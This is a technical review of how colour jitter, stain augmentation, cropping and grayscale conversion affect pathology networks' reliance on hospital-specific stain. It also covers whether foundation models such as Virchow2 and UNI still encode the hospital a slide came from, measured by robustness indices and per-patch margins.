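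Increasing colour distortion from an eighth of the normal strength to full strength raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, but lowered accuracy in ordinary training with labels from 77.0% to 75.7%. Networks trained with labels may still need colour changes, because both of these results come from tests on familiar kinds of photographs. In the experiments by Hermann and colleagues, which used labels, colour distortion made no real difference on photographs but raised accuracy on sketches by almost 6 points. Where hospitals differ in both stain and tumour rate, training with labels encourages a network to use colour, because colour helps predict the label.

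Training with colour distortion doesn't erase colour from the features. The SimCLR researchers trained a probe on the features that developers reuse to tell whether an image was in colour or grayscale. The probe was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 80% for guessing.

### From photographs to slides

Two crops of one slide share its stain, so a model can use the same shortcut on tissue and match them by stain. If a batch contains equal numbers of patches from 20 hospitals, each with a recognisable stain, the stain alone rules out about 95% of the wrong matches. The crops also share the slide's blur and compression, which colour distortion leaves largely unchanged.

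Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Flow Encoders*, show that SimCLR can fail badly when its two views share another cue. They gave every image its own random pattern in the top left corner, covering a ninth of the area. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 10.0%. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, stayed at about 56% with or without the pattern, well below SimCLR's accuracy on the unaltered images.

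The result probably overstates the danger from stain. The features had become useless for classification, since an accuracy of exactly 10.00% is what a classifier would get by giving every image the same label, and accuracy on the two larger collections in the study was also exactly at chance. The planted pattern was unique to each image, so the network could do the whole matching task using the pattern alone. But many slides from one hospital have nearly the same stain, so the network still has to use something else to tell them apart.

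### What the theory explains

*An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* describes when good matching leads to good classification. In it, Cui, Wen and Wang (2025) prove an upper limit on the classification loss:

classification loss ≤ (contrastive loss − c + d_class + d_image) / (1 − q).

Here d_class is the distance between the features of one view and those of the closest view of another image in the same category, and d_image is the largest distance between two views of the same image. The term q is the probability that the other images in the comparison include one from the same category, and c corrects for such cases. This version assumes that an image's features equal the average over its views. Without that assumption, d_image counts five times.

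The limit helps explain the colour shortcut. If a network's features record only average colour, two crops of a red car have similar features, so the contrastive loss and d_image are both small. But the features of a blue car are far from those of a red one, so d_class is large and the theorem no longer guarantees good classification. Colour distortion makes some views of the blue car reddish, which reduces d_class. It can likewise bring a pink-stained tumour from hospital B closer to a purple-stained one from hospital A.

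Cropping reduces d_class too, because two whole cars can look very different, but crops that show only a wheel are often alike. Very small crops increase d_image, because one view of a car may show a wheel and the other the windscreen. Stronger colour distortion involves the same trade-off, so the best setting is somewhere in between. In experiments on two collections of small photographs, the settings with the smallest sum of the two distances also gave the highest accuracy.

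The theory also suggests why colour distortion does so poorly alone. A whole photograph contains several parts with different colours, and one change of brightness per colour channel can't make all of them match another photograph. A crop is more likely to show a single part, so one such change is more likely to be enough.

Cui and colleagues also calculate that colour distortion halves their estimate of d_class for crops that show a single part, but this more specific claim is less convincing. Their calculation uses a separate brightness factor for every pixel, whereas the distortion they define uses one factor for a whole channel. Their model also draws the colour of a wheel from the same distribution in every photograph, so it omits the colours that two crops of one image share.

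The limit is also too loose to predict an error rate. With 100 equally common categories and 1,000 other images in the comparison, 1 − q is about 0.00004, so the formula multiplies everything in the brackets by about 23,000. The theorem shows which distances matter, but a pathology developer can't use it to decide how strong the colour changes should be.

### Cropping changes the apparent magnification

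Resizing a crop changes how large the cells look. The apparent scale is

apparent micrometres per pixel = scanned micrometres per pixel × crop width / output width.

Enlarging a crop from 112 to 224 pixels wide makes nuclei twice as wide, so a patch scanned at 0.5 micrometres per pixel looks like one scanned at 0.25. Resizing a 4:3 crop to a square also stretches the image, turning a round nucleus into an oval a third longer than it is wide.

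Resizing the crops does little harm in everyday photographs, where a dog can be near the camera or far away. On a slide, each pixel covers a known distance, and enlarged or misshapen nuclei can be a sign of cancer. Contrastive learning and related methods train a network to produce similar features for two views of a patch. If the views differ in scale, the network learns features that depend less on the size of nuclei. This may also reduce its reliance on scanner resolution as a shortcut, but it discards some diagnostic information.

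For this reason, Virchow2, a foundation model trained on 3.1 million slides, replaces the usual cropping. The standard recipe, from DINOv2, starts with a patch 224 pixels wide, selects between 32% and 100% of its area for the larger views, and enlarges the selection by up to 1.8 times. Virchow2 instead cuts views of about 224 pixels from random places in a region 392 pixels wide, which its developers call extended-context translation. They chose the larger region so that two views would overlap about as much as with the standard recipe. In the settings they tested beforehand, cell size varied by only about 5% and cell shape hardly changed.

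The evidence that this helps is modest. In the earlier study by Zimmermann and colleagues, the new cropping raised accuracy by an average of 0.89 points over seven tests. The gain was 1.28 points on the three tests with slides from the hospital that supplied the training data, which implies about 0.6 points on the other four. In their similar comparison for Virchow2, the new cropping alone slightly lowered the average on outside data. It helped there only when combined with a change to how training keeps the features of similar patches apart.

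The earlier study suggests a reason for this pattern. Features that preserve cell size and shape may work better on familiar slides than features that ignore them, but transfer less well to slides from elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the differences are small and the outside tests also covered different tasks.

### Changing magnification on purpose

Other developers use cropping to vary the magnification deliberately. According to *Magnification-Aware Distillation (MAD)* (2025), most pathology foundation models, including UNI and Prov-GigaPath, were trained almost entirely at 20× (about 0.5 micrometres per pixel). Virchow2 used four fixed magnifications, which still leaves gaps between them.

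*Mind the Gap* (2026) estimates the effect of such gaps. One of its two models assumes that training at x micrometres per pixel helps at y in proportion to

K(x,y) = (min(x,y) / max(x,y))².

If a quarter of the training patches come from each of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 micrometres per pixel, K averages 0.39 at 0.5 micrometres per pixel but only 0.31 at 0.75. The researchers tested this by training small networks on 200,000 slides. Drawing the magnification from the whole range, instead of the four fixed values, raised accuracy at in-between magnifications by up to 4 points without lowering it at the standard ones.

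*Mind the Gap* changes the scale of the source patch before training makes the views, so the network sees cells at many sizes. The standard recipe also changes the scale between two views of the same patch and rewards the network for ignoring the difference. A developer could vary the scale of the source patch without varying it between views, so the method in *Mind the Gap* doesn't contradict the choice made for Virchow2.

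Two other models vary the scale. *Pathryoshka* (2025), which compresses several foundation models into a smaller one, imitates changes of magnification with crops covering 25% to 100% of a patch's area. It keeps the crops nearly square, so nuclei can look up to twice as wide but are hardly stretched. *DaX* (2026) rescales all its slides to 0.5 micrometres per pixel, then trains over a continuous range of magnifications.

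Magnification also affects how models rank. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) ranked 11 models by the biology their features capture. Scoring them at 40× instead of 20× changed the order of 6 to 8 of the 55 pairs, depending on the settings. A comparison at a single magnification may therefore favour models trained at that scale.

None of these results shows that varying the scale makes a model reliable on a new scanner. One of the two benchmarks in *Mind the Gap*, for example, uses breast tissue scanned at 40× and resized to imitate lower magnifications. A network could do well on this benchmark and still fail on a scanner with a different lens, because resizing doesn't reproduce that scanner's sharpness or colours.

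## Do colour jitter and grayscale conversion stop a model from relying on stain?

Randomising colours in training makes a network much more accurate on slides with an unfamiliar stain, and converting every image to grayscale gives most of the same benefit. Neither method removes the site signature. Nearly all the experiments that showed these gains used training data in which recognising the hospital did not help with the diagnosis, so they provide less evidence about shortcuts like the one at hospitals A and B than the size of the gains suggests.

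### How stain jitter works

Stain jitter comes from Tellez, Balkenhol and colleagues (2018), in *Whole-Slide Mitosis Detection in H&E Breast Histology Using PHH3 as a Reference*, who wanted to detect dividing cells in breast tumours. Their method follows the way dye absorbs light. If a layer of dye lets half the green light through, twice as much dye lets a quarter through. Pixel values therefore don't change in proportion to the amount of dye, but their logarithms do. The optical density of a colour channel is

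OD = −log(I / I₀),

where I₀ is the light entering the tissue and I the light leaving it. When two dyes overlap, their optical densities add up. Stain jitter can therefore estimate the amount of each dye from a fixed table of dye colours, in which haematoxylin absorbs red, green and blue in the proportions 0.18, 0.20 and 0.08. The formula given earlier then changes these amounts at random and converts them back to a colour. Haematoxylin, eosin and a residual component each get their own factor α, usually between 0.95 and 1.05, and their own shift β, usually between −0.05 and 0.05.

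A pixel with one unit of haematoxylin and no other dye has the RGB values (134, 125, 192). Multiplying the haematoxylin by 1.2 gives (118, 108, 181), a darker version of the same purple. A random shift that adds 0.05 units of haematoxylin turns blank white glass very pale purple (247, 246, 251), whereas multiplying leaves it white.

Hue jitter shifts the hue of both dyes by the same amount. A shift of a tenth of the colour wheel can turn the purple nucleus from the earlier example, (100, 60, 140), into magenta, (140, 60, 132), and its pink surroundings, (230, 150, 190), into salmon, (230, 158, 150). Unlike hue jitter, stain jitter can imitate slides from a laboratory that uses more haematoxylin and the same amount of eosin, but its fixed table makes it worse at imitating slides from a laboratory whose haematoxylin is a different shade.

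Tellez and colleagues trained their network on slides that one laboratory had cut, stained and scanned. They standardised these slides first, so that the network couldn't learn from the data to tolerate different stains. They tested it on 50 breast cancer cases from elsewhere. With rotation, scaling, stretching and blur as the only augmentations, the best F1 score was 0.018. Adding stain jitter raised it to 0.412, and adding noise and ordinary jitter of brightness, contrast and colour raised it to 0.613.

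The score of 0.018 may make the original network look worse than it was. The method for finding candidate cells produced about 1,000 false candidates for every dividing cell. A detector that found 90% of the dividing cells and wrongly accepted 5% of the false candidates would have an F1 score of only about 0.03, even though it ranked the cells well.

### Augmentation against normalisation

Tellez, Litjens and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Quantifying the effects of data augmentation and stain color normalization* (2019). They trained networks for four tasks: finding dividing cells, finding tumour in lymph nodes, finding the cells that line prostate glands, and sorting bowel tissue into nine types. All the training slides came from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. The nine test sets had visibly different colours, and all but one came from other centres. The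 researchers tried 38 combinations of colour treatment and augmentation, and trained five networks per combination for each task, 760 in total.

The table gives the average AUROC over the nine test sets for some of these combinations, and the AUROC for lymph nodes from Utrecht, where colour caused the most trouble. All rows except those with only flips and rotations also include scaling, stretching, noise, blur, and brightness and contrast jitter.

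| Colour treatment | Augmentation | Average AUROC | AUROC, Utrecht |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flips and rotations only | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| None | Brightness and contrast jitter | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| None | Light hue and saturation jitter | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| None | Strong hue and saturation jitter | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| None | Light stain jitter | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| None | Strong stain jitter | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Grayscale | Flips and rotations only | 0.86 | 0.94 |
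| Grayscale | Brightness and contrast jitter | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Macenko normalisation | Flips and rotations only | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Macenko normalisation | Strong hue and saturation jitter | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Normalisation by a neural network | Flips and rotations only | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Normalisation by a neural network | Light stain jitter | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The AUROC of 0.18 at Utrecht is the clearest sign in the study that a network relied on colour. The network ranked healthy patches above tumour patches most of the time, consistently over five training runs. This was probably because the colours it had learned to associate with tumour at Radboud appeared mostly in healthy tissue at Utrecht. With stain jitter, the AUROC was 0.97. Grayscale conversion was almost as good even without brightness jitter, so the problem at Utrecht came mainly from hue and saturation.

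All the training slides came from one hospital, so the network didn't need to recognise hospitals for this failure to occur. Tumour and healthy tissue differ in average colour even within a single laboratory, and a network can learn to separate them at an exact shade. When the stain changes, that shade no longer separates them correctly. Colour jitter makes the exact shade unreliable during training, so the network has to use the structure of the nuclei and their surroundings, or the contrast between them.

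Tellez and colleagues found no substantial difference between stain jitter and jitter of hue and saturation, and only a slight advantage for light settings over strong ones. Even the light settings included brightness factors of 0.65 to 1.35 and contrast factors of 0.5 to 1.5. Without normalisation, however, light hue and saturation jitter did worse than strong. Strong augmentation lowered average performance on slides from Radboud itself by less than 1%.

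Normalisation was unnecessary once the network had trained with colour jitter. Light stain jitter without normalisation had the best average rank, 1.2, among the 38 combinations. Normalising a slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels took 22 to 218 minutes, depending on the method, whereas augmentation adds no time when the trained model is used. The neural network that normalised best was trained to undo strong colour jitter, so its success is partly due to augmentation.

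The researchers call the grayscale results mediocre and conclude that colour gives the network useful information. "Mediocre" seems too harsh, because grayscale with brightness and contrast jitter came about twelfth but had an average AUROC only 0.01 below the winner's. The largest gap was 0.028, on one of the prostate sets. The average also does not show how much brightness jitter matters for gray images. Adding it was part of the change that raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.94, as one would expect if the darkness of the stain remains a cue after hue is removed.

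The lymph node results are based on very few slides. The researchers trained on four slides from Radboud and tested on ten from each of the other hospitals, so the 1.2 million test patches come from only 40 slides.

### One unseen hospital in Camelyon17

Camelyon17-WILDS is a benchmark made from the same collection of lymph node slides. Networks train on patches from three hospitals and have to recognise tumours at another. Gao and colleagues used it to test stain jitter against augmentations developed for everyday photographs, and against methods that push a network to produce similar features for all hospitals. The networks started from random weights, and the results are averages over 20 training runs:

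| Training method | Accuracy, training hospitals | Accuracy, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| CutMix | 84.7% | 60.9% |
| MixUp (blends two whole images) | 86.9% | 69.4% |
| LISA (mixes images across hospitals) | 91.0% | 73.6% |
| RandAugment | 94.9% | 75.3% |
| DANN (trains against a hospital classifier) | 86.1% | 64.5% |
| DeepCORAL (matches feature statistics) | 92.3% | 62.3% |
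| Stain jitter | 96.7% | 90.5% |

Accuracy was 75.3% with RandAugment, the best of the alternatives, and 90.5% with stain jitter. RandAugment applies a few randomly chosen operations from a fixed list, which includes rotation and changes of saturation, brightness and contrast, but not hue. Stain jitter raised accuracy by 25 points compared with no augmentation. The published standard errors also imply that accuracy at the unseen hospital varied less from run to run, typically by about 4 points with stain jitter and about 12 without augmentation.

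CutMix lowered accuracy, and Gao and colleagues suggest that mixing patches distorts the appearance of the cells. DANN and DeepCORAL, which try to make hospitals harder to distinguish in the network's features, did not improve accuracy at a new hospital on this benchmark.

Gao and colleagues used mild jitter, with a strength between 0.05 and 0.1 chosen using images from a separate validation hospital. At 0.1, a pixel with one unit of haematoxylin can end up with 0.8 to 1.2 units. Jitter this weak probably helped more by preventing the network from learning exact colour thresholds than by reproducing the new hospital's stain.

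The 25-point gain comes from a single test hospital and a network without pretraining. When Gao and colleagues instead adapted the pretrained model CLIP, stain jitter raised accuracy at the unseen hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%. That removes about a quarter of the errors, but a developer who starts from a pretrained network shouldn't expect a gain of 25 points.

### Stronger colour changes

In *Augment like there's no tomorrow*, Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) argue that light augmentation looks sufficient only because most tests are too easy. Their method, StrongAugment, applies two to five operations to each image, drawn from a list of about 20. The list includes hue shifts of up to half the colour wheel, grayscale conversion, and separate scaling of the red, green and blue channels. They compared StrongAugment with RandAugment, a version of RandAugment that adds stain jitter,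 and TrivialAugment, another standard method.

The researchers trained the networks to recognise prostate cancer on slides from 30 patients in Helsinki. They then estimated the two dyes in each image of a Dutch test collection and weakened or strengthened each dye step by step. All four methods did about equally well on the original images. As the stain changed, the networks trained with RandAugment and TrivialAugment soon fell to chance, while StrongAugment's performance held up. StrongAugment also did better than RandAugment with stain jitter. Networks trained with the other methods failed even under brightness changes that their own training had included, so including an operation in training was not enough. Pohjonen and colleagues suggest that the number of operations per image matters as well as their range.

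A more realistic test used neighbouring slices of tissue from three patients, stained at four laboratories on three types of glass and scanned on two scanners, which gave 72 images. StrongAugment's AUROC was at least 0.03 higher than RandAugment's in 24 images, and at least 0.03 higher than that of the version with stain jitter in 10. It was lower by that much in only one. The design is good because the patients are the same in every condition. But with only three patients, the 72 images are far from independent, and the 10 where StrongAugment beat the stain-jitter version may reflect one or two difficult tumours.

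A test on a Canadian collection supports their argument about easy tests. Networks trained with either version of RandAugment matched StrongAugment on several other outside collections but scored only 0.6 to 0.7 on the Canadian one. The nine test sets used by Tellez and colleagues might not have revealed such a weakness either, so the slight preference for light jitter in that study is a weak reason to avoid strong jitter.

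StrongAugment also made networks robust to JPEG compression, which was not one of the distortions it applied. This is consistent with Alavi's finding that randomising four cues gives no protection against four others. In Alavi's experiment, the remaining cues predicted the label in training, so using them improved the network's predictions. For the Helsinki networks, compression was a new distortion and not a cue to the label. Strong augmentation can make a network robust to unfamiliar distortions without stopping it from relying on a distortion that helps predict the diagnosis.

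### Learning the stains from other hospitals

Developers can train a network to produce realistic stains instead of choosing ranges by hand. *Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (Wagner, Khalili and colleagues, 2021) presents HistAuGAN, which uses one encoder for the tissue's structure and another for its appearance. A generator then combines the structure of one patch with a randomly drawn appearance and the code of a chosen hospital. The resulting image should show the same cells as that hospital might have stained them. The generator can also produce intermediate stains by mixing two hospitals' codes.

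Wagner and colleagues first measured how well each augmentation mixes the colours of five hospitals. They described each patch by its average colour values, found its ten nearest neighbours, and scored how evenly those came from the five hospitals:

mixing = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln 5,

where pₖ is the share of neighbours from hospital k. The score is 0 if all ten come from one hospital and 1 if two come from each. Without augmentation it averaged 0.20, which is what nine neighbours from one hospital and one from another would give. Jitter of hue and saturation raised it to 0.48, and HistAuGAN to 0.85.

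They then trained tumour classifiers on one hospital at a time and tested them on the other four. HistAuGAN gave the best results at every test hospital, and its results also varied least between hospitals. For a score that summarises precision and sensitivity, the standard deviation across test hospitals was 0.22 with flips and rotations, 0.14 with colour jitter and 0.08 with HistAuGAN.

HistAuGAN had an advantage in this comparison. The version that Wagner and colleagues released had learned from all five hospitals, including the test hospitals. If they used the same version in the experiment, the classifiers were trained on imitations of the test hospitals' stains, whereas ordinary jitter used no information about those stains. The result shows what a developer could gain by collecting unlabelled slides from a hospital before using the model there, but it is weaker evidence about hospitals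 that nobody has sampled.

A generator can also change the tissue, whereas stain jitter with moderate settings doesn't move or redraw any cells. A pathologist compared 40 patches before and after HistAuGAN recoloured them. For 24, the two versions were hard to tell apart, and for 11 the changes wouldn't affect a diagnosis. The other 5 were unusable for diagnosis. If these proportions held in training, one recoloured patch in eight would keep its label but lose some of the evidence for it.

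### Mixing images by frequency

The most recent of these methods works on wave patterns instead of dyes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, use the Fourier transform, a relative of the cosine transform that Şirin and colleagues used. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its peaks lie. The amplitudes carry much of an image's general appearance, while the phases determine where the edges are. To alter a patch from one hospital, the method blends its amplitudes with those of a patch from another hospital,

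A_new = (1 − λ) A₁ + λ A₂,

and keeps the first patch's phases. The blending covers a randomly chosen square of the spectrum. If the square includes the lowest frequency, the patch's average colour changes too. With λ = 0.5, a patch with an average green value of 105 and a partner with 141 would give a new average of 123. Blending the finer waves also changes contrast and sharpness, which stain jitter leaves alone. Finally, the method mixes in some of the second patch's actual pixels to restore detail.

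Wang and colleagues' model reached 96.3% accuracy at the unseen hospital in Camelyon17-WILDS. It started from a network pretrained on unlabelled slides, which in this set-up can include slides from the new hospital, so the result isn't comparable with the 90.5% from stain jitter. The same network reached 91.4% without the new augmentation, so a fair estimate of the gain is about 5 points.

Blending amplitudes alone gave 95.3%, so almost all of that gain came from the frequency step. Blending pixels alone lowered accuracy to 69.8%, perhaps because it can mix part of a tumour into a patch that keeps the label "healthy", and the network then trains on a false label. Amplitude blending has a milder version of this problem, because amplitudes depend on how crowded the nuclei are as well as on the stain.

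### Converting every image to grayscale, or only some

Converting every image to grayscale, both in training and in use, prevents the network from relying on hue because it never receives any. If developers convert only a random share of the training images, the network still receives colour in use and can still respond to it.

Converting some of the patches to grayscale changes what the network learns. A gray patch has no hue, so the loss on gray patches stays high until the network learns another feature that predicts the label. This counteracts gradient starvation, in which the network learns an easy cue and the remaining error is too small to drive further learning. But, as the example of hospitals A and B showed, the network can still use hue in the patches that are still in colour.

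The best-known test of a mixture used everyday photographs. In *Representation Learning by Learning to Count*, Noroozi, Pirsiavash and Favaro (2017) trained a network without labels by cutting each photograph into four tiles. The network had to produce a list of counts for each tile and another for the whole photograph shrunk to tile size, and the four tile lists had to add up to the list for the whole photograph. Ideally, it would learn to count things such as eyes or wheels.

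The network could cheat if it could distinguish a tile from a shrunken photograph. It could then output the image's colour histogram for the whole photograph and a quarter of the histogram for each tile, and the sums would match without any counting. The colour fringes left by a lens make this possible, because they spread outwards from the middle of a whole photograph but run diagonally across a tile. Noroozi and colleagues therefore converted 67% of the images to grayscale and left 33% in colour, always treating a photograph and its tiles alike. They measured how well the learned features later helped another network to find objects:

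| Training images | Detection score |
|---|---|
| All in colour | 48.2 |
| All gray | 50.4 |
| 67% gray, 33% in colour | 51.4 |

Removing colour entirely scored one point lower than the mixture but 2.2 points higher than keeping all the colour. The study is therefore stronger evidence that removing a colour cue helps than that colour is useful. The one-point difference could also be chance, because each setting has only one score. Part of it may have come from the later detection task, if that used colour photographs, which a gray-trained network had never processed.

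These results apply only partly to stain. Grayscale conversion removes a lens fringe because the fringe consists of small differences between colour channels, but stain also changes how dark the tissue is, and that difference remains in grayscale. None of the tissue studies isolates the effect of converting some of the images to grayscale. StrongAugment comes closest. It draws two to five operations from about 20, which would turn roughly 10% to 25% of images gray, but Pohjonen and colleagues didn't test it without grayscale conversion.

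### What a gray image keeps and what it loses

The amount of dye remains visible in grayscale. In the earlier example, the purple nucleus converts to a gray level of 81 and its surroundings to 178. If another laboratory uses 20% more of both dyes, the same nucleus converts to 65 and the surroundings to 167. A network can use this difference between laboratories as easily as a difference in colour, unless brightness jitter makes it unreliable.

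Grayscale conversion also preserves sharpness and most of the texture that best distinguished hospitals in the study by Howard and colleagues. This helps explain why their networks could still identify the hospital from grayscale slides.

Grayscale conversion removes the difference between colours of equal brightness. A pale purple (150, 130, 190) and a deep pink (210, 110, 140) both become a gray of 143. In H and E staining, these could be a lightly stained nucleus and a dense patch of protein. Pathologists use this kind of colour difference to recognise eosinophils, immune cells whose granules stain bright pink. A network can often tell such structures apart by shape, and the small losses in performance in the 2019 comparison by Tellez and colleagues suggest that shape and brightness were nearly sufficient for the four tasks tested. The comparison doesn't show that the same is true for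 a diagnosis that depends on a rare cell type.

Converting every image to grayscale is a reasonable way to check whether a model relies on stain, and it may also reduce that reliance. If a network trained on grayscale images with brightness jitter does as well at new hospitals as one trained in colour, the developer can discard hue with little loss. If it does better, the colour network was probably relying on stain.

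### Why accuracy can rise while the hospital stays recognisable

Colour augmentation clearly improves accuracy at new hospitals, yet networks can still identify a slide's hospital after augmentation or grayscale conversion. Measurements by Wang and colleagues on Camelyon17 show both effects on the same slides. They trained separate classifiers for two tasks, with different augmentations. One task was to tell two hospitals apart using only patches with the same diagnosis. The other was to tell tumour from healthy tissue within one hospital. Guessing would give an error of 50% in either case. The last column adds the accuracy of the tumour networks described above:

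| Augmentation | Error, telling hospitals apart | Error, telling tumour from healthy | Accuracy, unseen hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 18.9% | 65.2% |
| RandAugment | 18.1% | 18.6% | 75.3% |
| Stain jitter | 2.9% | 11.6% | 90.5% |
| Frequency and pixel mixing | 12.0% | 7.3% | 96.3% (pretrained) |

With stain jitter, a classifier could still tell the hospitals apart 97% of the time. With RandAugment, it was much worse at telling them apart, but accuracy at the unseen hospital was also much lower. Across these four rows, accuracy at the unseen hospital rises with how well a classifier could detect tumours and has little relation to how well it could detect the hospital. Four rows are few, and the last benefited from pretraining, but the difference between RandAugment and stain jitter is large.

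Stain jitter raised accuracy by 25 points, but the formula Wang and colleagues use to explain their results predicts that it does harm. The formula comes from earlier work and predicts accuracy from two ratios, which should both be higher when accuracy is higher. Each ratio divides an error by the error for telling apart patches that differ in hospital and diagnosis. The ratios are 7.25 and 29.0 with stain jitter, and 7.50 and 94.5 without augmentation. The simple error rates are more informative here than the ratios.

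Both effects can occur together because a network can encode a cue without using it. A new slide still carries traces of its hospital in its stain, texture and blur, and a classifier trained to name the hospital will use them. But if the tumour network has learned to give little weight to small changes of shade, an unfamiliar stain no longer pushes its tumour score across the threshold. HistAuGAN's high mixing score doesn't rule out such traces. The mixing score measures average colours, so even if it were near 1, a network might still identify the hospital from texture.

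The training data also matter. In Camelyon17-WILDS, half the patches from every hospital show a tumour, so knowing the hospital doesn't help a network predict the label, and the network can retain the whole site signature without losing accuracy. The main danger in this benchmark is that a network learns a colour threshold that fits the training hospitals and fails elsewhere, which jitter prevents. The networks that Tellez, Wagner, Pohjonen and their colleagues trained on one centre at a time couldn't use differences in tumour rates between centres either.

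The networks of Howard and colleagues could use the hospital to predict the answer, because mutations and survival varied between the hospitals in their data. Colour augmentation and grayscale conversion removed only a small part of the resulting inflation in measured performance. Their augmentation was weaker in some respects, but that isn't needed to explain the difference in results, because a network in this situation can benefit from any trace of the hospital that jitter leaves behind.

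Researchers could test this explanation on Camelyon17 by selecting patches so that 80% contain tumour at one training hospital and 20% at another. They would keep the total number of patches the same and train with and without stain jitter. Jitter should still improve accuracy at the unseen hospital, because it would stop the network from relying on fixed colour thresholds. But accuracy should be lower than with balanced hospitals, because texture and blur would now help the network predict the label in training.

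## Do large pretrained pathology models still carry the site signature, and what reduces it?

Large pretrained pathology models still carry the site signature. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reported in 2026 that classifiers could identify which hospital a patch came from with 88–98% accuracy, using the features of 20 widely used pathology foundation models. Further training on images of the same tissue, stained and scanned in several ways, makes these features group patches much more by tissue and less by hospital, but it doesn't remove the signature and it lowers accuracy on some tasks.

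### Why pretraining can keep the signature

Most pathology foundation models learn without labels, by producing similar features for altered views of the same patch. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that this objective rewards features that capture any recurring structure. That includes tissue structure, but also a laboratory's staining or a scanner's texture, which recurs across thousands of slides.

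A trace stops being useful only if augmentation makes it differ between two views of the same patch. Stain jitter varies the amounts of dye between the views, at least within its range, but they still share most of the scan's other traces.

Adding slides from more hospitals doesn't change this, because each patch still comes from one hospital and its views share that hospital's traces.

### Counting neighbours

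A model can encode the hospital without a classifier using it, so researchers wanted to measure how strongly the hospital shapes a model's features compared with the tissue. The robustness index does this by looking at each patch's nearest neighbours, the patches with the most similar features. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced it in January 2025 as

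R = (neighbours of the same class) / (neighbours from the same centre).

They used 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancer types and five centres, and examined the 50 nearest neighbours of each patch. Features with no information would score 1 here, because the numbers of patches per cancer type match the numbers per centre.

Virchow2 scored 1.20 and was the only one of the ten models to score above 1. The other nine scored below 1, which means they grouped patches more by centre than by cancer type. Among these, UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

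The grouping also affected errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its neighbours, then examined the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For breast and colon cancer, which all five centres supplied, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours with Phikon-v2 came from the patch's own centre, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

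### PathoROB uses a different scale

PathoROB, a public benchmark that BIFOLD released with the company Aignostics and other partners, changed the formula. Neighbours that match a patch in both class and centre can't show which of the two brought them close, and neither can neighbours that match in neither. PathoROB ignores both kinds and calculates

RI = SO / (SO + OS),

where SO counts neighbours of the **s**ame class from an**o**ther centre, and OS counts neighbours of an**o**ther class from the **s**ame centre, added up over all patches.

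Suppose a tumour patch from hospital A has ten neighbours: six tumour patches from A, one tumour patch from B and three healthy patches from A. The PathoROB index is 1 / (1 + 3) = 0.25. The January 2025 index is 7/9 = 0.78, because seven neighbours are tumour patches and nine come from A. Both values are below the break-even point, which is 0.5 for PathoROB and 1 for the older index, so hospital outweighs tissue type.

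The two scales are easy to confuse. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) lists Virchow2 at 1.20, which is the older figure; Virchow2's PathoROB score is about 0.86. UNI2-h moved from below break-even on the older scale (0.93) to above it on the newer one (0.76). That change must come from the different patches and numbers of neighbours, not the new formula, because both indices fall on the same side of break-even for any given set of neighbours.

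PathoROB covers about 100,000 patches, 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. BIFOLD reports weaknesses in all 20 models. In one example, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal with high confidence because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

The hospital can be easy to identify even when a model's index is high. Virchow2 has an index of 0.81 on PathoROB's lymph node patches, which come from the Camelyon collection, yet Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital from a patch's nearest neighbours with 95.7% balanced accuracy. Most of those neighbours match the patch in both class and hospital, so they help to identify the hospital but don't count towards the index.

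### A margin for every patch

The index ignores so many neighbours that it can depend on a small part of the data. On Camelyon, Grisi and colleagues used the 11 nearest neighbours, as set by PathoROB's own procedure. Depending on the model, between 54% and 90% of the patches had no neighbour that counted and so didn't affect the score. Two models' scores can therefore be based on different patches. The problem was much smaller on PathoROB's other collections, where at least 67% of patches contributed.

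Grisi and colleagues propose a margin that every patch has. For each patch, they find the five nearest SO patches and the five nearest OS patches, however far away they are, and compare the average distances:

margin = (d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO).

If the OS patches are at an average distance of 0.3 and the SO patches at 0.2, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The margin is positive when tissue of the same class is closer and negative when tissue from the same hospital is closer. Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change it.

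These are the results for some of the models on Camelyon, which has tumour and normal patches from two hospitals:

| Model | Slides in pretraining | Hospital identified | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 95.7% | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 95.4% | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 97.7% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 35.4% |
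| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 98.6% | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 99.9% | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 99.9% | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | over 1 million | 100% | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | none | 91.2% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Thirteen of the 20 pathology models had a positive median margin, but even the best had a negative average margin across its worst tenth of patches. A model that looks robust on average can still be unreliable for a group of patients whose patches have negative margins.

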